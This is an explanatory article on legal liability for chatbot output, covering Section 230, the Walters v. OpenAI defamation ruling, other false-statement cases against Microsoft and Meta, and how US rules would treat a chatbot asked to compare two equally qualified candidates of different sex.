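Another American law could in theory shift responsibility from providers back to web authors. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can usually sue the user but not Meta. If the same rule covered chatbots, someone defamed in a ChatGPT answer could sue only the people who wrote the pages behind the answer, assuming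 they could be found.

Section 230 probably does not cover text that a model writes. A company loses the law's protection for content that it helped to create or develop, even "in part", and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two politicians who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI. But Gorsuch's remark was not a ruling, and some answers are harder to classify. A chatbot that quotes a false sentence from a newspaper article, with a link, is doing roughly what a search engine does, but if it summarises the article and leaves out the word "allegedly", the provider has introduced the error.

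The leading ruling on chatbot defamation was based on defamation law, not Section 230. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its limits and soon found that the claim was false. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage.

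That leaves room for a different result if a reader believes the falsehood and, say, refuses someone a job because of it. Other cases have ended without an answer. Microsoft's Bing search mixed up a businessman with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. A federal court in Maryland sent the claim against Microsoft to private arbitration. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who had complained about false statements, settled with Meta in August 2025 and agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. This gave him some influence over a much wider kind of slant than the false statements in his complaint.

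The Georgia ruling seems to assume a reasonable user who knows that ChatGPT makes things up, whereas the FTC's proposal seems to assume a reasonable consumer who trusts it. These assumptions are compatible if people expect a chatbot to be designed for accuracy but don't count on its answers being accurate. In that case, however, a company's warnings about errors don't protect it against a charge of deliberate steering.

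Defamation law also covers only a small part of output bias, because it requires a false statement about an identifiable person or organisation. A stereotype about women or a slant against restrictive migration policy is usually not about any specific person or organisation.

### One question under three sets of rules

Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that Anna and Anders have the same qualifications and asks which is more likely to succeed as a programmer. The training data contains far more mentions of male programmers than female ones, so a model that follows it closely picks Anders. The provider is considering training the model to disregard sex and answer that the information favours neither candidate.

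Under the FTC's proposal, the provider would have to consider whether the new answer is still an honest attempt at what the manager wanted. The number of male programmers in the corpus is not evidence about these two people, so if sex predicts nothing once qualifications are equal, the correction makes the answer more accurate and needs no disclosure. If sex did predict something and the provider suppressed it to be fair, the provider would have to tell users prominently. But a provider that left the stereotype alone would have to do very little. The FTC is concerned with deliberate steering and would presumably treat an uncorrected stereotype from the corpus as a limit of the technology, so a cautious company might conclude that it is safest to do nothing.

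Colorado's law would require nothing of the provider of a general chatbot whose policy prohibits using it for hiring. If the manager ignored that policy, Anna could sue the employer, but the law would not make the provider share liability. A provider that sold the chatbot as a hiring tool would have to tell the employer about the stereotype if it knew, and a court could hold it liable for part of the harm. It would then have a strong reason to make the correction, although the law does not require it to.

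If a federal agency were the customer, the provider would have to show that the answer was truthful and that the provider had not hidden an ideological judgement in the model. The answer "Nothing here favours either of them" should easily meet both requirements, and federal law already forbids agencies from preferring Anders because he is a man. An unrequested paragraph on unconscious bias in hiring might not meet both requirements, even if every sentence were well supported.

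The result changes if the manager asks what share of programmers are women. Official statistics report that share, and a model that answers "half" to counter a stereotype gives a false figure. The FTC and the procurement rules would both count that answer as a distortion, and Colorado's law gives developers no reason to make a model answer that way.
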